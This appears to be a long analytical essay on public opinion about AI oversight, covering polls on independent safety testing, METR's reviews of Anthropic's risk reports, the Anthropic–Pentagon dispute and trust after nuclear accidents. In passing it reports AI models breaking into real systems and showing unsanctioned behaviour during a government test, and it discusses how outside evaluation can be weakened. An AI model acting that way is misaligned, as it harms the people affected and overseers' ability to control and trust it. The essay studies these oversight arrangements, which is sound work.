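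In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development, and only 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The poll didn't offer an alternative to independent standards, so the 86% can't be compared directly with the narrow preference for government over company rules. But support was very high for a question that mentioned slower development, which suggests that the same people who distrust AI executives might let their companies keep developing AI under supervision.

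Fathom found similar support in the spring of 2026, when 86% of Americans again said verification was important "even if it slows innovation". 71% trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Respondents most trusted independent experts and non-profit organisations to ensure guardrails.

Fathom promotes such bodies, and ended its summary of the survey by calling for "a meaningful seat in AI oversight" for third-party experts. This gives it a reason to ask about independent experts in a way that makes them look good, though not a commercial one, because it is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from AI developers. The 61% for technology companies suggests that it didn't bias the question against the industry, since far fewer of Quinnipiac's respondents trusted AI companies' leaders.

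Support also weakened when Fathom made the choice more specific. On children's safety, the public was split between verifying a product before launch and allowing a faster launch with monitoring afterwards, which can catch a dangerous product only once it is on the market.

People who approve of independent standards may not have a particular body in mind. Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents three multiple-choice questions about AI, including which of four companies was known for developing it, and only 23% got all three right. Few people are likely to know which organisations test frontier models, let alone who funds them, so most people who say they trust independent experts are relying on someone else to have checked that independence.

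### A first test of the arrangement

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is probably the clearest example of what an outside check can currently do. One section of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that conclusion. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

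A newspaper headline could accurately report that an outside evaluator agreed with Anthropic, but someone who read only the headline would be more reassured than the evaluator was. The evaluator's agreement also doesn't extend to later models, since a more capable model could remove the main reason for it.

The review shows that a checker can publish criticism of the company it depends on for information. That is some evidence of independence, and better evidence than a wholly favourable report would have been. We can't tell from it how the evaluators would have behaved if they had concluded the risk was high.

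### Who pays the checker

Money is the most familiar threat to a checker's independence, as in the drug research Goldman cites. An evaluator that depends on fees from AI companies knows it could lose its next contract if it writes a harsh report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts in principle that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In the same post, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

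An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. METR needs inside access to frontier companies to do its job, so losing that access could hurt it as much as losing a client would hurt an accountant.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because the two organisations are too close. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to step aside, and Gyges doubts that METR's staff could meet the same standard.

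Requiring evaluators to have no personal ties to AI companies may be the right standard, but it would be difficult to apply at the moment. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have studied, worked or socialised together. An evaluator chosen for having no connection with that group might be easier for a company to fool. Accountants can keep their distance from the companies they audit because there are many accountants. Until there are more evaluators, disclosing ties and using several organisations with different connections are probably better remedies than excluding everyone who knows somebody at an AI company.

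Governments can pay for checks themselves, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute. The institute doesn't need fees from developers, but it does need developers to share their models. Governments could also charge every developer a levy and have a public body choose the evaluators. The industry would still pay, but no company could reward an evaluator for a favourable report by giving it more work.

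### What the checker may see

The October review was based entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the company's argument was coherent, but could not search its records for anything it had left out.

Even this limited access was useful. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the evaluators to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

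*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar case. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just below 2, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but most readers would not guess from it that the figure might be as high as 1.97.

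With deeper access, METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's mid-July models had crossed its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they already had, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low. Developers mostly set their own thresholds, so a second opinion on whether a model has crossed one is among the most useful things an outsider can offer.

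Preparing for an outside check can also reveal things a company has missed. While gathering records for METR, Anthropic noticed that its first search had skipped some of them, and only then found a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

Access is of little use to evaluators who lack the expertise to know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, made this point about the METR team, according to EconoTimes, and said that tests others can repeat matter too. If a second laboratory runs the same test and gets the same result, the public no longer has to rely on the first laboratory's word.

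### What the checker may publish

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback. Readers can therefore take the review as METR's real opinion, but they can't tell from a published review whether a company with such a right has blocked other reviews.

A right to block reports makes even honest reports less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a checker passes 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 95 ÷ 20 = 4.75. Someone who started at even odds should then think the model is about 83% likely to be safe.

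Now suppose that the developer hires three such checkers, who make mistakes independently, and publishes only one favourable report. A safe model will almost certainly get at least one pass, while a dangerous model will get one with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The report now only about doubles the odds that the model is safe, and the chance that it is safe is 67%, even though the report looks the same as before and the checker who wrote it was just as careful.

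The newer terms partly solve this problem. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR can disclose that information was redacted and whether any findings depended heavily on it.

The first time Anthropic used this right, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but often not their reasons. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

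That worry should concern the public as well as Anthropic's shareholders, since faster progress at other companies could be dangerous. But readers have to rely on METR to judge whether the redactions went further than that worry justified, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Readers of the October review can follow the whole argument, but the evaluators saw only what Anthropic had put in its report. In November the evaluators saw much more, but readers have to take their word for most of it. Giving evaluators more access shifts the public's deference from the company to the evaluators, which is an improvement only if the evaluators have fewer reasons to mislead people than the company does or are less likely to be wrong.

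A government tester can have more freedom to publish. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published a report of unsanctioned behaviour by an Anthropic model during a test, more than two months before *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gave Anthropic's own analysis. But a government also has its own secrets and interests, and may want to protect a company it depends on. Two checkers who answer to different people would be harder to influence than one.

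### What happens after a bad report

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisor away, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. He also thinks METR has too few staff for the job. He wrote this before Anthropic announced the new terms, but six people are still a small team for a company of Anthropic's size, and the right to publish doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

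Publicity can have some effect even without legal power. If a company threw out its evaluators after a critical report, customers, investors and politicians would notice. But they would have to care enough to act, and a company in a close race might accept a week of bad headlines.

The most recent international promise leaves companies much the same freedom. Several governments and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes rigorous evaluation standards as an "absolute necessity". The full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices.

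The declaration does not define what is appropriate or name anyone to decide it, so for now each developer will presumably decide for itself. A company could sign, conclude that outside testing of its next model would be disproportionate, and still claim to have kept its word. The signatories also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, but only the "non-sensitive" ones, which raises the same problem as Anthropic's redactions.

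Elsewhere, the text makes a firmer commitment: signatories will comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This could require a great deal of them in countries with demanding standards, but they have nothing yet to comply with in countries that have no standards.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Quinnipiac, by contrast, asked respondents about *requiring* companies to meet independent standards. A law could do that by making outside testing a condition of release, giving evaluators a right to the access they need, and letting someone other than the developer decide what happens when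 a model fails.

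## How party loyalty changes whom people side with

Few voters know who tests frontier models, or how. But when a government and an AI company have a public dispute, most voters recognise at least one of the people involved and know which party that person belongs to. A party cue is a signal about where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters use to form an opinion. A woman who has voted Republican for 20 years but never thought about military AI may reasonably suppose that a Republican defense secretary wants roughly what she would want if she had studied the matter. If she supports his demand but would have rejected the same demand from a Democrat, she is deferring to him.

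### How party cues work

Geoffrey Cohen ran one of the best-known experiments on party cues, reported in *Party over Policy* (2003). He asked liberal and conservative American students to judge either a generous or a harsh welfare programme. When he didn't mention the parties, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. When he told them which party supported the programme, liberals backed even the harsh one if Democrats did, and conservatives backed even the generous one if Republicans did. The students mostly attributed their opinions to the details of the programme and denied that the party had swayed them.

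Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as the minimum wage, so Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could truthfully attribute either one to him. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), they found that many Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard was his. Those most likely to follow him included strong Republicans, people who approved of him and people who knew little about politics.

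Party cues don't always outweigh the content of a policy. In experiments for *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock found that fuller descriptions of policies changed people's opinions at least as much as party cues did. Voters rarely get such descriptions of disputes about AI.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the main dates, taken from a later court opinion:

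- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- 24 February: Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives him three days to accept such a term.
- 26 February: Anthropic refuses.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply chain risk, which lets his department exclude it from its systems.
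- 6 March: The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, ruling 2–1 on a separate challenge, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. Morse argued on 20 November that the full court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

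The Pentagon's spokesman said it wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). The Pentagon did not say that it wanted robots to kill people unsupervised. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should set the limits, so a person could want strict limits on military AI and still think a supplier should not impose them.

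Voters had plenty of party cues to follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" months earlier, and quoted a researcher who saw a subtext of the company "not being aligned with the MAGA agenda". But Anthropic had recently given a former Trump deputy chief of staff a seat on its board. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had worked on an earlier Pentagon AI project that Google's staff opposed, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable". A Republican who followed the story closely could have found respectable reasons to take either side.

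### What happened when a pollster named the two sides

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters conducted from 8 to 12 March. Change Research first asked what should happen if a private AI company does not want the US military to use its software for certain purposes. Of the respondents, 42% said the company should have the right to decide, whatever the military wants. Another 23% wanted the two to work out a compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology, with or without the company's agreement.

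The survey also described the actual dispute. It told voters that Anthropic's rules limit military uses of its technology to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth says AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. It then asked whose side they were on:

| | Anthropic | Hegseth and his department |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 47% | 31% |
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
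| Republicans | 14% | 62% |

Change Research's summary doesn't break down the first question by party, but we can estimate the smallest possible shift among Republicans. Suppose Republicans made up 40% of the sample, as they did in another poll of likely voters taken that week. Even if all of the 17% who chose military access in the first question were Republicans, they would make up only about 43% of Republicans (17 ÷ 40). Since 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth in the second question, at least 19% of Republicans must have moved to the military's side.

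Some of them may have moved for reasons other than the names. The second question left out the compromise, so people who wanted one had to pick a side or say they weren't sure. But its descriptions of the two positions should, if anything, have helped Anthropic, because preventing misuse sounds sensible and a duty "without conditions" sounds extreme. Republicans still preferred Hegseth by more than four to one, which suggests that his name strongly influenced their answers.

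A pollster could settle this by asking half the respondents about Anthropic and Hegseth, and the other half about "an AI company" and "the military", with everything else the same. Change Research did not report dividing its sample this way.

### How other pollsters asked

On 25 February, the day before Anthropic refused, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include technology companies. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% thought technology companies have a duty to limit the use of their products, even against the government's wishes. When respondents had to choose, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have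 to give the military full access.

From 6 to 8 March, Data for Progress (2026) asked 1,251 likely voters whether the government "should be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access" to their technology. For "use in military operations", 39% agreed and 53% disagreed. For "use in analyzing citizens' personal data", 29% agreed and 66% disagreed. The question on military operations first gave both sides' arguments, including the Pentagon's need to keep its advantage over China and Russia. But "compel" and "unrestricted" are strong words, and more voters might have agreed with "requiring companies to honour lawful military requests".

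Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted on the same three days, asked 2,200 adults what the government should do if a company refuses to let its technology be used for "domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons". 41% chose "Negotiate limits or safeguards", 12% would require the company to allow those uses, 16% would ban it from doing business in the US, and 31% weren't sure. The options did not include respecting the refusal or buying from another company. People who wanted either of these had to choose negotiation or say they weren't sure, so the 41% is not comparable with ITIF's 53%.

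The three sponsors were all unlikely to welcome a result that favoured the Pentagon. Demand Progress, which published the Data for Progress poll, campaigns against warrantless surveillance. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation had signed a letter calling for Congress to investigate the designation. The sponsors also presented their results selectively. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) mentions that 52% of Republicans opposed forced access to citizens' data, but not that 55% of them supported it for military operations. ITIF's press release says that 50% of Americans saw penalising Anthropic as government overreach, but that figure covers only people who had heard of the dispute. Among all adults, it was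 47%.

Later in March, the Quinnipiac University Poll, which had no sponsor with a position to promote, asked 1,397 adults about military AI without mentioning any company or politician. They opposed the military using AI to select targets (36% in favour, 51% against) and split almost evenly on using it in surveillance for security purposes (45% in favour, 44% against).

The gap between the parties varies enormously with the question:

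| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | ITIF | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits | ITIF | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses | ITIF | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalising Anthropic is overreach (people aware of the dispute) | ITIF | 57% | 39% | 18 |
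| Government should not be able to compel access to analyse citizens' data | Data for Progress | 74% | 52% | 22 |
| Oppose using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | ITIF | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Government should not be able to compel access for military operations | Data for Progress | 67% | 36% | 31 |
| Oppose the military using AI to select targets | Quinnipiac University Poll | 72% | 27% | 45 |
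| Side with Anthropic over Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% | 64 |

The parties agree completely that a human should make the final decision. They are furthest apart, by 64 points, when they have to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth. Party cues in the question can't explain all of that gap, because Quinnipiac found a 45-point gap without naming anyone. Republicans may be keener on military technology. By late March, some of them may also have learned from the news which side their party was on.

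Republican opinion may have hardened as the dispute went on. On 25 February, 44% of Republicans who had heard of it called a penalty necessary for national security, and 39% called it overreach. Two weeks later they favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The questions were different, though, and a person could side with Hegseth on military access and still think blacklisting the company went too far.

In ITIF's poll, 50% of people who had heard of the dispute called a penalty overreach and 35% called it necessary, compared with 47% and 29% of all adults. People who hadn't heard of it must therefore have favored "overreach" over "necessary" by a wider margin than those who had. This may be another sign that Republicans start out sympathetic to the company and change their minds when they learn who its opponent is, but we would also expect it if people who follow such news are more hawkish to begin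 with.

### Why people back a company they don't trust

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, yet many supported one against their own government. These positions can be consistent. A tenant who dislikes her landlord may still be glad if he refuses to let the police into her flat without a warrant. His refusal protects her whether or not he is a good man, and she can support it without wanting him to make other decisions about her life.

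The ITIF poll shows that people distinguish between putting AI companies in charge and letting them refuse some uses of their technology. When Morning Consult asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, only 14% named AI companies, the same share as named the military. An independent scientific or ethics review board did best, with 22%, and 25% weren't sure. Yet 53% of the same sample, evidently including many who would not put a company in charge, would let AI companies restrict how others use their technology.

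Anthropic's refusal may also have looked more sincere because the company was risking a $200 million contract, though a cynic could reply that the good publicity was worth a lot too.

People can support an AI company's refusal because they agree with it, without deferring to the company. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons would be happy with any company that refused to supply them. To find out whether people defer to AI companies on military matters, a pollster would have to ask people about a refusal they dislike, such as a company refusing to let the military use its model to defend hospitals against cyberattacks. Change Research's general question comes closest, because it didn't specify which purposes the company objected to, and 42% still said the company should decide.

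### Limits, distrust or property rights

People could have sided with Anthropic because they agreed with its limits, because they distrusted this particular government, or because they thought a company can do what it likes with its own product. The polls provide better evidence about some of these explanations than others.

Agreement with the limits probably explains much of Anthropic's overall support. In the ITIF poll, 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 70% thought that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution. But this agreement can't explain the split between the parties, because Republicans gave nearly the same answers as Democrats. If the two polls reached similar Republicans, 81% of whom want a human to decide and 62% of whom side with Hegseth, then at least 43% hold both views (81 + 62 − 100). They could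 do so consistently if, for example, they trust the armed forces to keep a human in charge, or think that Congress should set that requirement rather than suppliers.

Belief in property rights is the easiest explanation to test, because someone who holds it consistently should object to compulsion whatever the government wants the technology for. Only 36% of Republicans objected when the purpose was military operations, so at most 36% can have objected on this principle in both cases. The share rose to 52% when the purpose was analysing citizens' data, so at least 16% of Republicans cared about how the government would use the technology. Among Democrats, 67% objected in the military case and 74% in the data case. More Democrats than Republicans could therefore have objected on principle, but Democrats seem unlikely to be the keener defenders of private property, so they probably opposed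 both uses for other reasons.

Among Trump voters who left comments in the Change Research survey, a common argument against Anthropic was that a company that takes government money should let the government use what it paid for. One Republican compared Anthropic to a fork maker that tells customers they can't use its forks right-handed.

Distrust of this government fits the Democrats' answers well. Confidence in the government's handling of AI seems to depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a reversal, with Democrats more sceptical than Republicans in February 2026 of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Distrust also extends well beyond one party, since 61% of adults in the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance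 tools without abusing them.

Independents, who have no party leader to follow, backed Anthropic by 60% to 17%. This suggests that, without party loyalty, more people would have sided with Anthropic than with the government. It doesn't show whether independents liked the limits or disliked the government.

The polls can't separate distrust of this government from party cues. A Democrat with good reasons to think Hegseth would misuse Claude would give a pollster the same answer as one who opposes whatever he supports. Every poll here covered the same administration, so we don't know how people would respond if a Democratic defense secretary made the same demand. If Democrats and Republicans switched sides, party loyalty would be the most likely reason. If Democrats still backed the company, they were probably objecting to the demand itself.

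### Is deference on AI becoming partisan?

The dispute divided the parties sharply, but most Americans still don't see AI as either party's issue. The AP-NORC poll, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

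Polls that push people to choose give a misleading picture of loyalty. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 84% of Republicans preferred their own party on AI, but almost everyone in that poll picked a party. Voters as a whole chose the Democrats by 51% to 46%. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll had the Republicans ahead by 42% to 40% (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Both leads were within the margin of error.

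*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), an October poll by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, let respondents answer that they trusted neither party or were unsure. On AI, 32% trusted Democrats more, 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans more, and 44% trusted neither or were unsure. That last share was only 20% for immigration and 26% for jobs and the economy, issues on which people have had decades to learn what each party stands for.

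Trump gets poor ratings on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how he was handling it. Navigator found 52% disapproval, or 61% excluding the 15% of respondents who didn't answer either way. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found in September that 57% thought he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March.

*Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's overall job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Democrats were much surer about his AI policy, with 86% disapproving. The parties still agreed on priorities, with 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans putting safety ahead of innovation. A party leader can't move his supporters far on an issue if they don't know his position. Among Republicans, 42% thought Trump cared most about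 innovation, 28% thought he cared most about safety, and 30% weren't sure.

There are some signs that Democrats and Republicans are growing further apart on the pace of AI. Around the beginning of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In July, the figures were 68% and 56%. By late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Trump had been arguing publicly against a slowdown, so Republicans may have been following him. But the September poll came from a different organisation, and the change between the two YouGov polls is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

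In early 2025, Americans' ideology was only weakly linked to how they rated AI scientists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, but found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A party leader who wanted to turn supporters against AI scientists could therefore build on some existing distrust.

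So far, party loyalty affects which side people take in a particular dispute more than which institution they want in charge of AI. Republican leaders haven't given their supporters a consistent position on who should be in charge. Hegseth insisted that a company could not set limits on the military, while Trump told technology executives in the autumn that AI companies should "self-regulate". A loyal Republican could agree with both statements and still not know whether the party would back the company or the government in the next dispute.

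Most people who run AI companies are also too obscure to serve as party cues. In Navigator's October poll, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Elon Musk, who is far better known and has worked closely with Trump, shows how that could change. Americans as a whole viewed him unfavourably by a margin of 20 points, while Republicans viewed him favourably by 31.

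## How accidents and track records change deference

An accident gives people a better reason than party loyalty does to change whom they rely on. Someone who can't follow an engineer's calculations can still see that the reactor he called safe has melted down. Risk researchers have studied how much trust such news destroys and how much good news it takes to restore it.

### Why bad news counts for more

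The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust builds slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it, an idea known as the asymmetry principle. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes how Slovic and his colleagues tested it. They gave 103 participants 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant, for example that it kept good records or that it kept poor ones. Participants said whether each statement would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and by how much.

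Slovic reported only the most extreme answers, which could have exaggerated the difference between the effects of good and bad news, so Eiser and White reanalysed all the answers. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 on average and good news raised it by 3.07. If these effects added up, managers would need about three pieces of good news to make up for two pieces of bad news. But participants judged imaginary events in a single sitting, so the study measured the size of each reaction, not how quickly trust recovers over months or years.

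Slovic's explanation was that bad news is more definite. An accident or a lie happens on a particular day, while a day on which a nuclear plant runs safely hardly seems like an event. People may also find bad news more believable. In another experiment that Eiser and White discuss, people trusted a message saying a food colouring was harmful more than one saying it was safe.

The statements differed a great deal in how much they changed trust. A local board's authority to close the plant raised trust more than any other good news. Falsified records lowered it most, and a cover-up was also among the most damaging items. A serious accident that the staff brought under control lowered trust less than almost any other bad news on the list.

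### When good news counts for just as much

Many people already disliked nuclear power, so bad news about it matched their views. To test whether this explained why bad news had a larger effect than good news, Eiser and White wrote six good and six bad events and told participants that the events had happened in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed less negatively.

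Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They found that people who were clearly for or against it interpreted events to fit their existing view, while bad news counted for more than good news among people in the middle. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which covered the nuclear industry and the food supply, also found that people's reactions depended on both the type of news and how much they had trusted the industry beforehand.

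The kind of good news matters as well. Eiser and White compared single events with policies, which affect how a plant behaves on many occasions. In a small experiment on nuclear plants, the average change in trust, ignoring its direction, was:

| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Policy | 1.69 | 1.68 |

The asymmetry disappeared for policies. Managers might therefore gain more trust by adopting a good policy than by publicising a good deed. But the participants read about the policies as facts, whereas a company that announces a safety policy also has to convince people that it will follow the policy.

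### Nuclear power after three accidents

Polls taken after real accidents avoid the problem of hypothetical events. But most of them measure support for nuclear power, and a person can lose trust in a plant's managers while still wanting the electricity.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 apparently harmed no one's health. The pollster Harris regularly asked Americans whether they favoured building more nuclear plants. According to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, supporters' lead over opponents fell from 26 percentage points to 1 shortly after the accident. By August it had recovered to 19. Opponents led twice in October and November, around the time the official inquiry reported, but by January 1980 supporters led again by 12 points.

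Support for new nuclear plants fell after the Three Mile Island accident, even though people's view of the danger barely changed. In October 1978, 64% of Americans called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, and 67% did in the week after the accident. Majorities consistently accused the operator, Metropolitan Edison, of concealing the danger. Perhaps people lost confidence in the industry more than in the technology, but the polls didn't show whether the people who suspected a cover-up were the ones who turned against new plants.

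Before-and-after polls can also make an accident appear to have caused a change that came earlier. Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears* reports that opposition to a nuclear plant in one's own area rose from 45% in 1976 to 60% in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident. But Harris had already found 56% opposed in October 1978. If the two pollsters' questions were comparable, most of the increase happened before the accident.

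The explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986 was far worse, and spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. In *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, Hohenemser and Renn (1988) compared polls from 11 countries. Opposition to nuclear power rose by about 30 points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, but by only 12 in France and 6 in the United States. Opposition tended to rise most where people received the highest doses of radiation. The correlation between dose and the rise was 0.82, so differences in dose could account for about two-thirds of the variation between countries (0.82² ≈ 0.67).

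Hohenemser and Renn concluded that the public had judged the danger fairly accurately. People couldn't measure the fallout themselves, but the media reported radiation levels, mostly correctly. Governments in countries with more fallout also tended to do more to protect people, which may itself have alarmed the public. Suspicion of the government doesn't always turn people against a technology. Some 63% of the French thought their government was not telling the truth, yet opposition to nuclear power rose much less in France than in most of the other countries.

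After a year, a little under half of the increase in opposition remained. Hohenemser and Renn suggest that some supporters wavered and then returned to their old view, while people who were undecided before the accident became opponents and stayed that way.

In the Netherlands the effect lasted much longer. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) reports four surveys of a Dutch sample. People turned against nuclear power in the month after the accident and softened over the next five months, but by the end of 1987 they were more hostile than ever. Good Authority's *Nuclear Accidents and Support for Nuclear Power*, drawing on the Dutch national election study, found that voters' opposition to new plants stayed high for about a decade. In the United States, a review of 26 years of polls found that Chernobyl had little effect. IEEE Spectrum's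 *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that American opposition had grown most in the early 1980s, alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe.

Estimates of how much the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan reduced support for nuclear energy vary widely. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) used a survey of 41 countries, not including Japan, from the weeks after the accident. It found 46.5% support, compared with 51% before the accident. But the 51% came from people's memories of their earlier views, and the Dutch surveys after Chernobyl had found only a weak link between how much people said they had changed their minds and how much they really had. Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* reported a much larger fall, from 54% to 38%, in a poll for Reuters.

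Latré and colleagues found larger falls in countries closer to Japan, such as 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea. When they left out China, South Korea and Vietnam, distance no longer made a significant difference. Press freedom also didn't explain which countries changed most.

GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011) compared polls from 2005 and the summer of 2011. The table shows the share of people who opposed building new reactors:

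| Country | 2005 | 2011 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51% | 82% | +31 |
| Russia | 61% | 80% | +19 |
| France | 66% | 83% | +17 |
| Germany | 73% | 90% | +17 |
| United States | 49% | 58% | +9 |
| Japan | 76% | 84% | +8 |

GlobeScan described the United States as an exception to the trend, because support for new reactors there hardly changed (40% in 2005 and 39% in 2011). But opposition there rose slightly more than in Japan, apparently because fewer Americans were undecided in 2011. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with Fukushima, since the surveys were six years apart.

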